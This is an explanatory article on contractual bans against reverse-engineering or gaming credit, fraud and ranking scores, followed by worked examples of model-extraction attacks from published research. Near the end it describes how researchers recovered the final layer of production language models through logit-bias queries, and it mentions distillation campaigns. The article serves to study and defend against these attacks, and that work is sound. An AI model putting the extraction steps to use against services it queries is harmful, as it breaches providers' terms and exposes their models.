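# Bans on reverse-engineering or manipulating scoring algorithms, and how much protection secrecy gives

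## What do platforms forbid, and why?

A scoring algorithm is a rule or trained model that turns data about a person, an item or a message into a number or rank used to make a decision. Banks use such scores to choose borrowers, online shops to decide which payments to block, search engines to rank web pages, and marketplaces to rank sellers. The companies behind the scores usually keep at least part of the method secret, and many have terms of use that forbid working out the method, building a copy of it, or supplying data designed to distort its results. The companies say these rules protect the score. Researchers in computer security and economics disagree about how much protection the rules give, and how far courts will enforce them is a separate question.

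Sift, an American company, sells fraud scores to online businesses. A business sends Sift data about an event on its site, such as a purchase, and gets back a score that helps it judge whether the event is fraudulent. Under section 5.4 of Sift's *Terms of Service* (2024), the business agrees not to "reverse engineer, modify, adapt, or otherwise attempt to gain unauthorized access to" the service. Reverse engineering means working out how something operates by examining it or watching its behaviour. The business also agrees not to use the service to build a competing product or help anyone else build one. These limits also apply to the scores and any other information derived from the service. This matters because the customer never has Sift's model but accumulates the scores it would need to reconstruct it.

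Section 5.4 therefore bans working out the method and bans one use of a copy. It does not ban distortion, although the customer accepts responsibility elsewhere in the contract for the accuracy of the data it sends. Sift's 2013 terms were blunter, forbidding customers to submit data that was "false, incomplete, out of date, or misleading".

Credit companies use similar wording with more technical detail. Advantage Credit (2026), which supplies credit scores to lenders, forbids clients to reverse engineer the scores or use them for "model development or model calibration", which means building their own model or adjusting one until its output matches the scores. Clients also may not disclose a score to the consumer it describes unless the law requires it or Advantage Credit consents in writing. FinThrive, a reseller of the FICO score (the American credit score made by Fair Isaac), bars customers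 from trying to "emulate the functionality" of the scores. This covers more than discovering how the score works, because someone can build a model that reproduces the numbers through different internal steps without learning how the original works.

The payments company Stripe, which scores card transactions for businesses that issue cards, has perhaps the most exact ban on copying. Its *Issuing Signals API (Preview)* (2026) bars those businesses from using the scores to validate, train, enhance or deploy any machine-learning model that is derived from Stripe's service, substitutes for it or closely resembles it. They also may not store the scores or use them to develop any commercial fraud-detection product.

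Search engines and marketplaces are mainly concerned with distortion. Google defines spam as "techniques used to deceive users or manipulate our Search systems into featuring content prominently", and content that breaks its spam policies may become ineligible to appear in results. The definition now also covers attempts to manipulate the AI-generated answers in Google Search, which Google added without an announcement, according to Gizmodo. In a notice on its seller forum, Amazon lists forbidden ways of inflating a product's search rank, including "search-find-buy", in which a seller gets shoppers to search for a chosen phrase, then find and buy the seller's product, so that the purchase looks like ordinary demand. eBay has a broader rule, warning that "any attempt to manipulate our site or policies" may lead to action against the account.

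The two groups of clauses bind different people. Sift contracts with the shop, and Advantage Credit with the lender. A contractual ban on reverse engineering therefore binds Sift's business customers, who are better placed to copy the score, but not a thief with a stolen card, who has the strongest motive to beat it. Google, Amazon and eBay deal directly with the websites and sellers they rank, and can demote or suspend them without going to court.

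Bans on reverse engineering are common. ConductAtlas' *Acceptable Use Restrictions, Cross-Platform Comparison*, a tracker of terms of service, covers 272 platforms and shows one sample restriction for each. For Netflix, Peloton, HubSpot and the business-data firm Dun & Bradstreet, among others, the sample is a ban on reverse engineering. Most of these bans seem to be standard protection for software, so the tracker is a poor guide to how many companies aim to protect scoring algorithms in particular.

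### The parts of a score, and which of them can be secret

A scoring algorithm starts from features, which are inputs such as the number of late payments on a credit file. Raw data rarely arrives in that form. Sift shows three spellings of what looks like one name and address ("Smith Ln", "Smith Lane", with and without a middle initial) in a guide for the people its customers screen, and explains that it converts raw data into structured features a machine can process. It also says that more features make its service more accurate and that new patterns of fraud emerge daily.

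Each feature then gets a weight, which sets how far it moves the result. In a simple model the builder estimates the weights from past cases whose outcomes are known. For the tests in VantageScore's *Negative Data Suppression and Impacts on Credit Score Models* (2022), the credit-scoring company used logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome. If *p* is the probability that a borrower defaults and *x₁* to *xₙ* are the features, the model has the form

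log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *b₀* + *b₁x₁* + … + *bₙxₙ*

where the *b*'s are the weights. The builder then rescales the result into a convenient range in which, for most credit scores, a higher number means a lower risk. A lender compares the number with a threshold, also called a cut-off, and approves the applicants above it.

An invented score makes the parts easier to follow. Suppose a lender computes

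score = 700 − 40 × (late payments) − 2 × (percentage of card limit in use) + 3 × (age of oldest account in years)

and approves anyone who reaches 640. A borrower has one late payment, a ten-year-old account and a card with a $5,000 limit, of which she has used $3,000, or 60%. Her score is 700 − 40 − 120 + 30 = 570, and the lender refuses her.

Her options depend on which parts of the formula she knows. If she knows only the features, she can tell that a lower card balance would help, but not by how much. If she also knows the weights, she can work out that ten percentage points of card use lower her score by 20 points, half as much as a late payment does. If she knows the threshold too, she can calculate that she needs to reduce the balance to 25% of the limit, or $1,250, and that reducing it further would not help her meet the threshold.

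The training data and the date of the next update can also be secret. The training data are the past cases from which the builder estimated the weights, so anyone who had them and knew the method could estimate the weights again. A borrower who has learned this month's weights can use them only until the lender changes the formula. If she does not know when that will happen, any long and expensive plan to raise her score is risky, because the formula may change before she finishes.

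Companies differ in which parts of their scoring they keep secret. Advantage Credit requires its clients to acknowledge that the factors behind the scores are proprietary, and Agility Credit, another reseller, forbids lenders from discovering the "confidential and proprietary criteria" that the credit bureaus and Fair Isaac use. Yet VantageScore's *Lender FAQs* name six categories of behaviour that its model covers: payment history, utilization (the share of available credit in use), age and mix of credit, new credit, balances, and available credit. They also explain that each category's contribution is based on its past relation to default. Fair Isaac once guarded its criteria more closely. According to InternetNews' *Credit Where Credit's Due*, an undated and openly hostile column, it hurriedly released them while California's legislature was drafting a bill on score disclosure. Publishing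 the categories does not reveal the formula, since "utilization" could stand for a single percentage on one card or for a dozen separate features.

The scoring company often does not set the threshold. Sift lets each customer decide what to do with a score, so two shops may treat the same score differently. Sift may also show customers the main data inputs that contributed to a particular score. This helps a shop's staff review a doubtful order, but it also reveals, for each order, some of what the ban on reverse engineering is meant to keep hidden.

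### Copying, gaming, improvement and auditing

One broadly worded clause can cover acts that have little in common. Copying, which computer scientists call model extraction, means building an exact or approximate replica of the scoring algorithm from its outputs. Gaming, or manipulation, means changing the inputs to raise a score without changing the quality the score is meant to measure. Improvement means raising the score by changing that quality. Auditing means testing the system for error, bias or unlawful conduct, from outside or with access the company grants.

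The borrower with the $3,000 balance shows how hard it can be to tell gaming from improvement. Card companies generally report a balance to the credit bureaus once a month, so only the debt on that day counts. She pays $2,500 just before then. The bureau records a balance of $500, or 10% of her limit. Her invented score rises from 570 to 670, and the lender approves her.

If she paid from her wages and means to keep the balance low, the payment was an improvement, because she owes less than before and is probably a safer borrower. The payment was gaming if she borrowed the $2,500 from a relative for a week and will run the card up again as soon as the bureau records the lower balance, since her total debt has not changed.

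A third case falls awkwardly between these two. Suppose the borrower has always paid her card in full each month, a few days after the reporting date, and now pays a few days earlier. Her finances haven't changed, so by the definition above this too is gaming. But the old balance made a careful borrower look indebted, and the new one describes her better, so the lender's prediction becomes more accurate because she responded to the rule. All three borrowers look identical to the lender, which sees only the balance on the reporting date. A ban on "manipulation" that depended on intent would require evidence that the scoring algorithm doesn't receive.

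FICO does not forbid borrowers to act on what they know. Its consumer site offers a simulator that, according to FICO's *Terms of Use*, is meant to approximate how various actions would affect a person's score, provided that the person's situation is reasonably typical and nothing else changes. Our borrower could use it to test a payment on her card before making it. The same terms prohibit users from reverse engineering the site's content without written permission, and a program that sent the simulator ten thousand questions to recover the weights would probably break that rule. The ban therefore begins somewhere between a single question about one's own score and systematic extraction.

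FICO's customer agreement requires buyers to acknowledge that they are not seeking its products for the purpose of improving their credit record or rating. The clause appears under the heading "Not a credit repair organization", and its likely purpose is to keep FICO outside the American laws on firms that sell help with bad credit. It limits what FICO can be said to be selling, but does not forbid buyers from improving their credit.

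Auditing a scoring algorithm can involve the same technique as copying it. Someone who wants to know whether a credit score treats two neighbourhoods differently may submit or collect many cases, record the scores and estimate how the result depends on each feature. A competitor would take the same steps. The two differ in how they use the findings, but a plain ban on reverse engineering makes no allowance for that. Section 5.4 of Sift's terms has no exception for research. FinThrive's clause on FICO scores also forbids using them for validation and benchmarking, which are routine ways of checking whether a model works. Stripe's general services agreement qualifies its ban with the words "except as Law permits", but doesn't specify what the law permits.

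Fannie Mae's *Additional Terms and Conditions for VantageScore 4.0 Historical Credit Score Data* (2024) are meant to allow research but prevent reverse engineering. Fannie Mae, which buys and guarantees American mortgages, released past VantageScore 4.0 scores at its regulator's direction, to help the mortgage industry move to newer credit scores. Users can link each score to published data about the same loan. Academic institutions, investors and others may do research with the linked data and publish their results if nobody can use them to recover the scores or identify a borrower. They may not use the data "to reverse engineer any credit score model". Fannie Mae had reason to forbid this, because a large table of scores matched with loan features is close to an ideal training set for a copy of the model. But the boundary between research and reverse engineering is uncertain. For example,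 a study of how strongly the score falls as a borrower's debts rise would be ordinary mortgage research, but it would also estimate part of the model.

### The reasons for the bans

One reason for these bans is that a score stops predicting accurately once people game it. In a 1975 discussion of monetary policy, the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once an authority tries to use it for control. This idea is now known as Goodhart's law, usually shortened to say that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

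A hypothetical lender has 1,000 applicants. Half have low card balances, and 25 of those 500 will default, a rate of 5%. The other 500 have high balances, and 100 of them will default, a rate of 20%. The lender approves only applicants with low balances, so its default rate is 5%. Then 200 of the high-balance applicants learn the rule and hide their debts on the reporting day. If they are typical of their group, 40 of them will default. The lender now approves 700 people, of whom 65 will default, and its default rate rises to 9.3%.

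The feature becomes even less informative if the people most eager to game it are the ones in most trouble. Suppose 30% of the 200 who game it default, or 60 people. The approved group now has 85 defaults among 700 people (12.1%), and the refused group has 40 among 300 (13.3%). The gap between the groups has shrunk from 15 percentage points to 1.2, although only a fifth of the applicants changed anything.

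Google's *Why keeping spam out of Search is so important* describes a version of this in web search. A low-quality page can contain all the right words and phrases for a query, so Google's language systems cannot identify unhelpful pages from content alone. Matching words were once a good sign of relevance, but they are very easy to add. Google's *Detecting spam to bring you relevant and reliable results* reports that the company's systems find 40 billion spammy pages every day. This is the company's own figure, and it does not include spam that the systems miss.

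The damage from gaming depends on the feature. Repeating a keyword is easy, but a borrower cannot honestly acquire a ten-year-old credit account in a week. The argument for secrecy is therefore strongest for features that are easy to fake, and much weaker for features that people can change only by becoming better borrowers or sellers. At least one large freelance platform has hidden its rating method from the workers it rates to stop them gaming it.

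Copying raises a different, financial concern. The expensive part of a scoring algorithm is usually the record of outcomes behind it. To learn which borrowers default, a lender has to make loans and lose money on some of them. Sift pools data from all its customers in what it calls a global model, and customers report whether particular events turned out to be fraudulent. A rival that trained a model on Sift's scores would benefit from those reports without collecting any. Sift's *Terms of Service* (2022) barred customers from using the service to build a competing product, and the 2024 version also barred them from facilitating the building of one.

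This is the same sort of reason that supports patents and trade secrets. It has little to do with the score's accuracy, because the original predicts just as well after a rival copies it perfectly. A copy may lower the price for customers, but it may also discourage the next company from collecting the data.

A copy of a scoring algorithm threatens its accuracy if it reaches people who want to cheat, because they can practise on it. A thief who tests a stolen card on a live payment system takes a risk with every attempt, since each one leaves a record and the bank may block the card. On a copy, he can try a thousand combinations of amount, address and time of day, then use only the most promising ones on the real system. Fraudsters already work by trial and error where they can. Stripe, for example, has a separate risk level for "card testing", in which attackers try card numbers until they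 find a valid one.

Google makes a related argument when it declines to share its specific techniques for fighting spam, saying that disclosure "would weaken our protections and ultimately make Search much less useful". The claim is plausible, but Google gives no evidence for it there. Security engineers have long distrusted "security through obscurity", meaning defences that fail once an opponent knows the design. Google openly names forbidden practices, such as stuffing a page with repeated keywords or "cloaking" (showing the search engine different content from what visitors see), but withholds how it detects them.

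Gaming can also harm users who do not cheat. A search page has only one first place, so a seller who games the ranking to move up pushes another seller down. The same happens in the lender example if the lender has money for only 500 loans. Before the gaming, all 500 low-balance applicants got one. Afterwards 700 people qualify, and if the lender picks among them at random, about 143 of the original 500 go without. eBay justifies its listing policies as keeping "a level playing field", and Amazon warns that rebate schemes used to inflate rankings may harm customers as well as other sellers.

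Gaming can also spread for this reason. In BuzzFeed News' *Some Amazon Sellers Are Paying $10,000 A Month To Trick Their Way*, one interviewee said that manipulation had become so common, and Amazon so slow to deal with complaints, that some sellers felt compelled to break the rules too. People who break rules often offer that excuse, so the testimony deserves some caution, but the incentive is real. Once enough competitors buy their rank, a seller who refuses to do the same loses sales, so a ban that the platform seldom enforces does the most harm to sellers who obey it.

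The remaining reason, which companies do not advertise, is that secrecy hides faults. A scoring algorithm may rest on wrong data, put people at a disadvantage for something irrelevant, or predict badly, and outsiders who cannot examine it will have trouble proving any of this. The contracts add to the problem, since Sift gives no assurance that its results "will be accurate or complete" and Stripe accepts no liability for the accuracy of its risk scores. A shop that buys such a score must therefore judge it by its results, but it usually learns of only one kind of error. If the shop accepts a fraudulent order because of the score, the cardholder complains and the shop loses the money. If it blocks an honest order, the customer usually goes elsewhere and nobody records a mistake.

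None of this proves that either company has anything to hide. Disclaimers of accuracy are standard in software contracts, and Sift requires customers to investigate complaints about decisions and send back corrections. Still, a company with a poor model would write the same ban as a company with an excellent one, and give the same respectable reasons for it, so the wording of the clause doesn't show which kind of company wrote it.

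### A score with no competitors: selecting tax returns for audit

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the United States tax authority, keeps a scoring formula secret even though it has little commercial motive to do so, since it sells no scores and has no rival that could copy the formula. The formula, known as the Discriminant Function, or DIF, scores individual tax returns. A high score means that an audit is likely to change the tax due, judging by past experience with similar returns. IRS staff then review high-scoring returns and decide which to examine.

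Congress has protected this secrecy in section 6103(b)(2) of title 26 of the United States Code. Under that section, no law requires the IRS to disclose the standards it uses, or will use, to select returns for examination, or the data behind those standards. The protection therefore covers the training data as well as the features, weights and threshold. It applies only if the Secretary of the Treasury determines that disclosure would seriously impair tax assessment, collection or enforcement. Private companies' terms contain no such condition, so Sift does not have to show anyone that disclosure would do harm.

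Secrecy helps keep dishonest taxpayers from gaming the audit formula. Suppose the formula added many points whenever charitable deductions passed 10% of income. If taxpayers knew that, dishonest ones would claim 9.9%, and the feature would lose most of its value for finding them. A less creditable reason for secrecy is that it can hide unfair treatment. If the formula disproportionately selected one group of taxpayers for audits without good cause, secrecy would make it harder to trace the pattern to the formula.

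The statute limits what the government must reveal but does not forbid taxpayers from guessing what is withheld. In practice, the IRS gets more protection from how little anyone can observe. A taxpayer normally files one return a year, never sees its score, and learns at most whether an audit followed. Sift's customers, by contrast, can receive a score for every event they submit, along with the inputs that contributed most to it. In computer security this is called query access, meaning that they can submit inputs and see the resulting scores without seeing the model.

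## How can a secret scoring model be copied through its answers?

A company that keeps its scoring algorithm on its own servers can still reveal it through the scores it returns, because each score carries some information about the model's weights. If the model is simple, an outsider who can query it can collect a few scores and solve for the weights exactly. If it is complex, she can use the answers to train an approximate copy, called a surrogate model. She may need a handful of answers or many millions, depending on the model, how much information each answer contains, and how freely she can choose her queries.

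### Solving for the weights

Suppose a payment company scores online orders for fraud with a logistic regression on three features: the number of failed payment attempts before the order (*a*), the age of the customer's account in years (*b*) and the value of the order in hundreds of dollars (*c*). Its secret formula is

log-odds = −2.0 + 0.8*a* − 1.5*b* + 0.4*c*

where the log-odds are log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) and *p* is the estimated probability of fraud. A shop that buys the score sees only *p*. Its engineer knows the three features and the type of model, but none of the four numbers in the formula.

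She sends four invented orders. The first has zero for every feature, like a free trial requested from a brand-new account. Each of the others raises one feature by 1.

| Query (*a*, *b*, *c*) | Answer *p* | Log-odds | Change from the first query |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | 0.119 | −2.00 | |
| (1, 0, 0) | 0.231 | −1.20 | +0.80 |
| (0, 1, 0) | 0.029 | −3.51 | −1.51 |
| (0, 0, 1) | 0.168 | −1.60 | +0.40 |

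She gets the constant from the first answer and a weight from each change in the last column. The second weight comes out as −1.51 instead of −1.50 only because the answers are given to three decimal places. A score in points, like the invented lender's score in the previous section, is even easier to copy because she can subtract one answer from another without converting anything.

A model of this kind with *d* features has *d* + 1 unknown numbers, so *d* + 1 queries are enough, provided that each gives information the others don't. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, called this equation solving and tried it on logistic regressions that they had trained on public data. They needed 41 queries on average and 113 at most, and the copies made the same decision as the originals on every input they tested. The number of queries depends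 on the number of features, not on the size of the training data.

Rounding the answers gives only limited protection. If the company reports whole percentages, the engineer sees 12%, 23%, 3% and 17%, and the same subtraction gives weights of about 0.78, −1.48 and 0.41. Rounding causes the largest errors near 0% and 100%. A reported 3% could stand for anything from 2.5% to 3.5%, a range of 0.35 in log-odds, while a one-point range around 50% spans only 0.04. She can therefore estimate the weights more accurately by choosing inputs whose answers are near 50% and by changing each feature by a larger amount. A $500 order from the same new account returns 50%, and dividing the change in log-odds by five gives a third weight of 0.40.

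Tramèr and colleagues also tested rounding the answers of logistic models that sort cases into several classes. Rounding to four or five decimal places made no difference to the copies. Rounding to two or three made the copies worse, but they were still far better than those the team could train from decisions alone.

### When the answer is only yes or no

Many people never see their score and learn only that a lender refused them or a shop blocked their order. Suppose the shop blocks any order with a fraud probability of at least 50% (log-odds of zero or more) and reveals only whether it blocked the order.

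An outsider can still find the point where the decision changes. From a new account with no failed payments, the shop accepts an order for $0 and blocks one for $1,200, so the cut-off lies between those amounts. She tries the midpoint, $600, and the shop blocks it. It accepts $300, accepts $450, blocks $525 and accepts $487.50. This method, called bisection, halves the range that could contain the cut-off with each query. Five queries have narrowed the range around the true cut-off of $500 from $1,200 to $37.50, and ten would narrow it to a little over a dollar.

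She repeats the search after one failed payment and finds a cut-off of $300. With a year-old account and no failed payments, the cut-off is $875. So a failed payment counts as much as $200 of order value, and a year of account age offsets $375 of it. If she sets the weight on each $100 at 1, the other weights are 2 for a failed payment and −3.75 for a year of age, with a constant of −5. Multiplying these by 0.4 would give the secret formula. She can't discover the 0.4, because doubling or halving every number in the formula leaves the decisions unchanged. But she doesn't need it to predict which orders the shop will block.

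The three searches took about thirty queries, whereas the engineer with access to probabilities needed four. They also show that an outsider can measure a feature that comes only in whole numbers, such as failed payments, by its effect on a feature that she can vary smoothly.

Lowd and Meek published a method of this kind in *Adversarial Learning* (2005), which studies how an adversary could learn enough about a spam or fraud filter to get past it. The method works on any linear classifier, a model that adds up weighted features and compares the total with a threshold. When Tramèr and colleagues ran it on their logistic regressions, it needed about 2,050 queries on average and 5,650 at most, roughly fifty times as many as equation solving. It doesn't work for models with more than two possible outcomes. It also fails if the service converts the user's data into other features before scoring,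 because the user can no longer vary those features smoothly.

### Following the branches of a decision tree

A decision tree sorts cases with a series of questions, such as whether income exceeds $30,000, until each case reaches an end point, or leaf, with its own score. The equations above can't be used to copy a tree because its score jumps from one leaf to another instead of changing gradually.

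Tramèr and colleagues used the exact score to identify which leaf of a decision tree an applicant reaches. An outsider submits an applicant, notes the score, and then changes one feature at a time. If the score stays the same, the applicant has probably reached the same leaf. If it changes, she has crossed a dividing line, which she can locate by bisection, and found another leaf to explore. Some services made this easier by accepting incomplete applications. When the tree reached a split on a missing feature, it stopped and returned the score for that point, so an outsider could work out the tree from the top down.

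On BigML, a company that hosted models for other businesses, the team copied a 26-leaf tree trained on German credit records. It recovered every path, using 1,150 queries when it included incomplete applications and 1,722 when it sent only complete ones. The fingerprint works less well when many leaves share a score. For another tree, which had 193 leaves but only 28 distinct fingerprints, the copy made with complete inputs matched the original on 92% of the test cases, while the copy made with incomplete inputs matched it on all of them.

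### Training a surrogate

A large neural network may have millions of weights, combined in ways that leave no simple equations to solve, so an outsider usually imitates its behaviour instead. She submits realistic inputs and trains her own model on the pairs of inputs and answers. She can then submit the cases her model is least certain about and train it again. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation, and companies routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models. Distillation without the owner's permission is a form of model extraction.

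Scores make better training material than decisions do. A decision to accept an order looks the same whether the fraud probability was 1% or 49%, but the score shows how close the order came to being blocked. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Caliber*, add that when a model chooses among several classes, its full set of scores also shows which classes it treats as similar.

Tramèr and colleagues found that small neural networks were much easier to copy when they returned probabilities than when they returned only decisions. The networks had a single hidden layer, which is a set of intermediate calculations between the features and the answer. With probabilities, an average of 5,410 queries produced copies that matched the originals on more than 99.9% of inputs. With decisions alone, copies trained on twenty times as many queries matched on about 99% of the test cases. Choosing the queries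 strategically gave little improvement over choosing them at random for the neural networks, but it helped with simpler models. An average of 827 queries produced copies of logistic regressions that matched the originals on over 99% of inputs, again from decisions alone.

These percentages measure agreement with the original model, which researchers also call fidelity. They don't measure accuracy, which is how often a model is right. Suppose the payment company's model judges 900 of 1,000 past orders correctly, and a surrogate makes the same decision on 950 of the 1,000. The surrogate is right 950 times, and so better than the original, if the original was wrong in all 50 disagreements, but it is right only 850 times if the original was right in all of them. Two independently built models can also each be right 900 times and still disagree on 200 orders, if they never make the same mistake.

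A competitor who wants to sell fraud scores needs an accurate copy and doesn't need it to repeat the original's mistakes, but someone who wants to predict how the original will treat a particular order needs a copy that matches it, mistakes included. Even then, the match doesn't have to be close. Tramèr and colleagues cite concurrent work by Papernot and others, in which surrogate models that agreed with the target on only about 80% of test cases were good enough for designing inputs that fooled it.

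Agreement also depends on the cases used to measure it. The incomplete copy of the 193-leaf tree agreed with the original on 92% of realistic cases but on 86% of cases drawn evenly from all possible inputs. A copy that does well on ordinary orders can still do badly on strange ones, which may matter more to an outsider looking for loopholes.

### Commercial prediction services in 2016

By the mid-2010s, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and BigML sold machine learning as an online service. A customer uploaded data, the service trained a model, and the customer or other users paid for each prediction. Google and BigML also let the model's owner charge other people to use it. All four services returned detailed confidence values with their predictions.

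Tramèr and colleagues attacked models they had trained in their own accounts on Amazon's and BigML's services, using the same interfaces as any paying user. On Amazon, copying a model that recognised handwritten digits took 650 queries and 70 seconds, and cost $0.07. Copying one that predicted people's incomes took 1,485 queries and cost $0.15. The copies agreed with the originals on every input tested. Copying the BigML credit tree took ten and a half minutes, nearly all of it spent waiting for the service to reply.

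Amazon's service was harder to copy because it transformed the data before scoring it. It divided each numerical feature into ranges and gave each range its own weight, without telling users where the boundaries were. The team found the boundaries by changing one feature at a time and watching for a jump in the output. They also found that Amazon treated an omitted feature as zero in the model's internal calculation, which let them isolate the weights one by one. When the documentation didn't explain part of the system, they guessed how it worked, built a copy based on that guess, and checked whether its outputs matched the original's.

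The experiments showed that copying a model could expose its training data as well as its weights. One type of model, which none of the services offered, includes training examples in its formula, and the team recovered recognisable images of digits from it. They also studied a model that recognised the faces of 40 people. Earlier researchers had reconstructed faces by repeatedly querying such a model, which took roughly 800,000 queries for all 40. Copying the model first and reconstructing the faces from the copy took 41,216. For a credit score, the equivalent danger would be an outsider learning something about the borrowers in its training data.

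In February 2016, the team told the affected services about the attacks. Their paper suggests returning less detailed answers and refusing incomplete queries, but does not record any changes by the services.

### One layer of a language model

Eight years later, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) applied the same idea to language models, the much larger systems behind products like ChatGPT. A language model writes text by repeatedly scoring every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* showed how to recover the last layer, the final set of weights used to calculate these scores.

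Before the last layer, the model condenses the text so far into a list of *h* numbers. The last layer is a table of weights that converts them into one score per token. There may be 100,000 tokens but only a few thousand numbers in the list, so every full set of scores is a mixture of *h* underlying patterns. Imagine a tiny model with five tokens and *h* = 2. Each answer contains five scores, but once an outsider has two answers, neither of which is a multiple of the other, she can reproduce every later one by adding multiples of those two. For a larger model, she can collect answers until she can build every new one from those she already has. The smallest number of answers she needs to build the rest is *h*, the width of the model. The patterns also give her the last layer, except for an unknown mixing of its columns that the researchers prove nobody can undo from the scores alone.

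OpenAI's service returned log-probabilities, a rescaled version of the scores, for only the five most likely tokens. But users could add a bias to chosen tokens to make the model more likely to choose them. The researchers biased four unlikely tokens enough to push them into the top five alongside the token that normally ranked first, read off the results, subtracted the bias, and moved on to the next four. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the basic version of this method takes about 25,000 queries to rebuild one full set of scores, although the researchers also found more efficient variants.

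The team recovered the last layers of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for $4 and $12. It found the widths of two versions of the much more widely used GPT-3.5 for $200 and $800. It estimated that recovering the last layers of those versions would cost $2,000 and $8,000, but did not do so, to protect the weights. OpenAI had given permission for the work and confirmed the widths.

After the researchers disclosed the attack, OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to block it or make it more expensive. The paper recommends measures such as removing the bias option or not allowing it to be combined with log-probabilities, since having both makes the attack about ten times cheaper. OpenAI had already withdrawn a similar combination in 2023. Such changes also hurt honest customers, some of whom used the bias option to keep a model's output within set limits.

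Carlini and colleagues see no immediate practical use for the layer they recovered and no obvious way to extend the attack to a second layer. *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (2024) lists other isolated parts that researchers have stolen, including prompts and the procedure that picks the next token from the probabilities. It then examines in theory whether anyone can efficiently copy a whole language model of a much simpler, older type. Nobody in these studies copied a large commercial language model exactly. Imitating one is more realistic. In 2026, Wang and colleagues cited a report by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, that described distillation campaigns involving more than 16 million exchanges.

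### What attackers can copy now

*A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) sorts the known attacks into five classes. Query-based attacks use a model's ordinary inputs and outputs, as all the examples above do. Data-driven attacks use other data that the attacker has or can generate, which helps when the attacker can make few queries. Side-channel attacks measure physical traces of the computation, such as its timing, power use or electromagnetic emissions. Gradient-based attacks use information about how small changes in the input affect the output. The fifth class covers methods designed for particular kinds of data, such as text, images or networks of connections.

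Query-based attacks matter most for a company that sells scores, because every customer can query the model. Side-channel attacks generally require the attacker to get near the hardware or share it.

The survey also shows that some models are much easier to copy than others. An attacker can typically recover the exact weights of a linear model, including logistic regression, with one to four queries per weight. In principle, this applies to many traditional credit scores. Exact recovery is also possible for small neural networks built from ReLU units, which output zero until their weighted input rises above zero and then increase in a straight line. It becomes impractical as networks grow, so attackers who want the behaviour of a large one generally have to settle for a surrogate. Some researchers have trained a model to predict another model's design from its answers, which can help an attacker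 decide what sort of surrogate to build. In general, the more an attacker already knows about the features, the type of model or the training data, the fewer queries she needs.

### How explanations leak the model

Many companies offer some explanation to people who are refused a loan, and that explanation can reveal far more about the scoring model than the score does.

One common method reports the gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes as each feature changes. In the fraud example, the gradient of the log-odds is (0.8, −1.5, 0.4) for every order, and these numbers are the model's weights. If the company instead reports the gradient of the probability, the outsider would see slopes of about 0.084, −0.158 and 0.042 for the order with all features at zero. Dividing each by *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.105, gives the three weights, and the score supplies the constant. She can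 therefore copy the model from one explained answer instead of four ordinary ones.

*Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) shows how to extend this to a neural network with one hidden layer of ReLU units. As long as the same units are switched on, the network behaves like a linear formula and its gradient stays constant. When a change in the input switches a unit on or off, the gradient jumps, and an outsider can work out that unit's weights from the size of the jump. The paper's algorithm moves along a random line through the possible inputs, finds each jump by bisection, and then works out the remaining plus and minus signs. The number of queries it needs grows slightly faster than the number of hidden units and does not depend on the number of features. Without gradients, an outsider would have to change each feature separately to estimate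 the slopes, which would multiply the number of queries by roughly the number of features.

They also ran experiments on image classifiers. Copying a one-layer model with 784 inputs took one query with a gradient or 784 without. For a more complex network that recognised handwritten digits, making a copy that was 95% accurate took 10 queries with gradients or 1,000 without. Smoothing the gradients, as some explanation tools do, gave almost no protection. Gradients helped less with larger models. For two deeper networks that classified photographs, they cut the number of queries needed to reach 75% accuracy by a factor of ten. The list of main contributing inputs that Sift may show its customers is less revealing than a gradient if it leaves out how much each input contributed, but customers can still use it to see which features to investigate first.

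Another kind of explanation, called a counterfactual explanation, tells people what would have changed the decision, such as "you would have qualified with $10,000 more income". It is often more useful to an applicant than a list of weights, but it also reveals a point on or near the boundary between acceptance and refusal, which an outsider would otherwise have to find by bisection.

If the counterfactual is the smallest possible change, it also reveals the direction of the boundary, because the shortest route to a straight line or flat surface meets it at a right angle. In the fraud example, the shortest route from any blocked order to the boundary changes the three features in the proportions −0.8 to +1.5 to −0.4. One such explanation is therefore enough to work out every decision the model would make. Real explanations are less exact, because failed payments are counted in whole numbers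 and companies may suggest a realistic change instead of the smallest one.

Lenders normally explain only refusals, so an outsider may need several attempts before she gets an explanation. Dissanayake and Dutta (2024), in *Model Reconstruction Using Counterfactual Explanations*, calculate her chance of copying the boundary of a linear model. If a fraction *v* of all possible inputs leads to refusal and she submits *n* random ones, the chance is 1 − (1 − *v*)ⁿ. With 30% of inputs refused, it is 83% after five queries and 97% after ten.

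For neural networks, Dissanayake and Dutta trained surrogates on counterfactuals. Earlier attackers had treated each counterfactual as an ordinary accepted case, which misplaced the surrogate's boundary because training tends to keep a boundary some distance from its examples. Dissanayake and Dutta instead trained the surrogate to treat these points as close to the boundary. With 400 queries, their surrogates agreed with the original on 96% of test cases in a set of home-equity credit records released by FICO and 99% in a set of credit-card records, compared with 91% and 89% for the earlier method. Their target networks were small, with 30 units in their hidden layers, so the results give little indication of how many queries it would take to copy a large commercial model. Agreement also depended on the type of explanation, falling to about 80% on the home-equity data with one method designed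 to suggest realistic changes.

### When copying is hard

Most of these attacks rely on the outsider being able to invent inputs and get prompt answers. People who are scored often can't do either. A borrower has only her own credit record, and changing it takes time and money.

In the fraud example, a customer whose account is two years old can vary the value of her orders but not the age of her account. Even if the shop showed her the fraud probability each time, she would learn only that her own log-odds are −5.0 + 0.4*c*. She could not tell how much of the −5.0 comes from her account's age and how much from the constant, so she could not work out how the model scores customers with older or newer accounts.

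A group can overcome this by pooling its members' results. Four customers with sufficiently different accounts and orders could supply the four equations. Dissanayake and Dutta point out that applicants have a legitimate reason to pool results, because applying for a credit card can lower one's credit score, and other people's experience can help them estimate their chance of approval first. The shop that buys the score is in a stronger position than any such group, because thousands of real orders pass through its system and it may not need to invent any.

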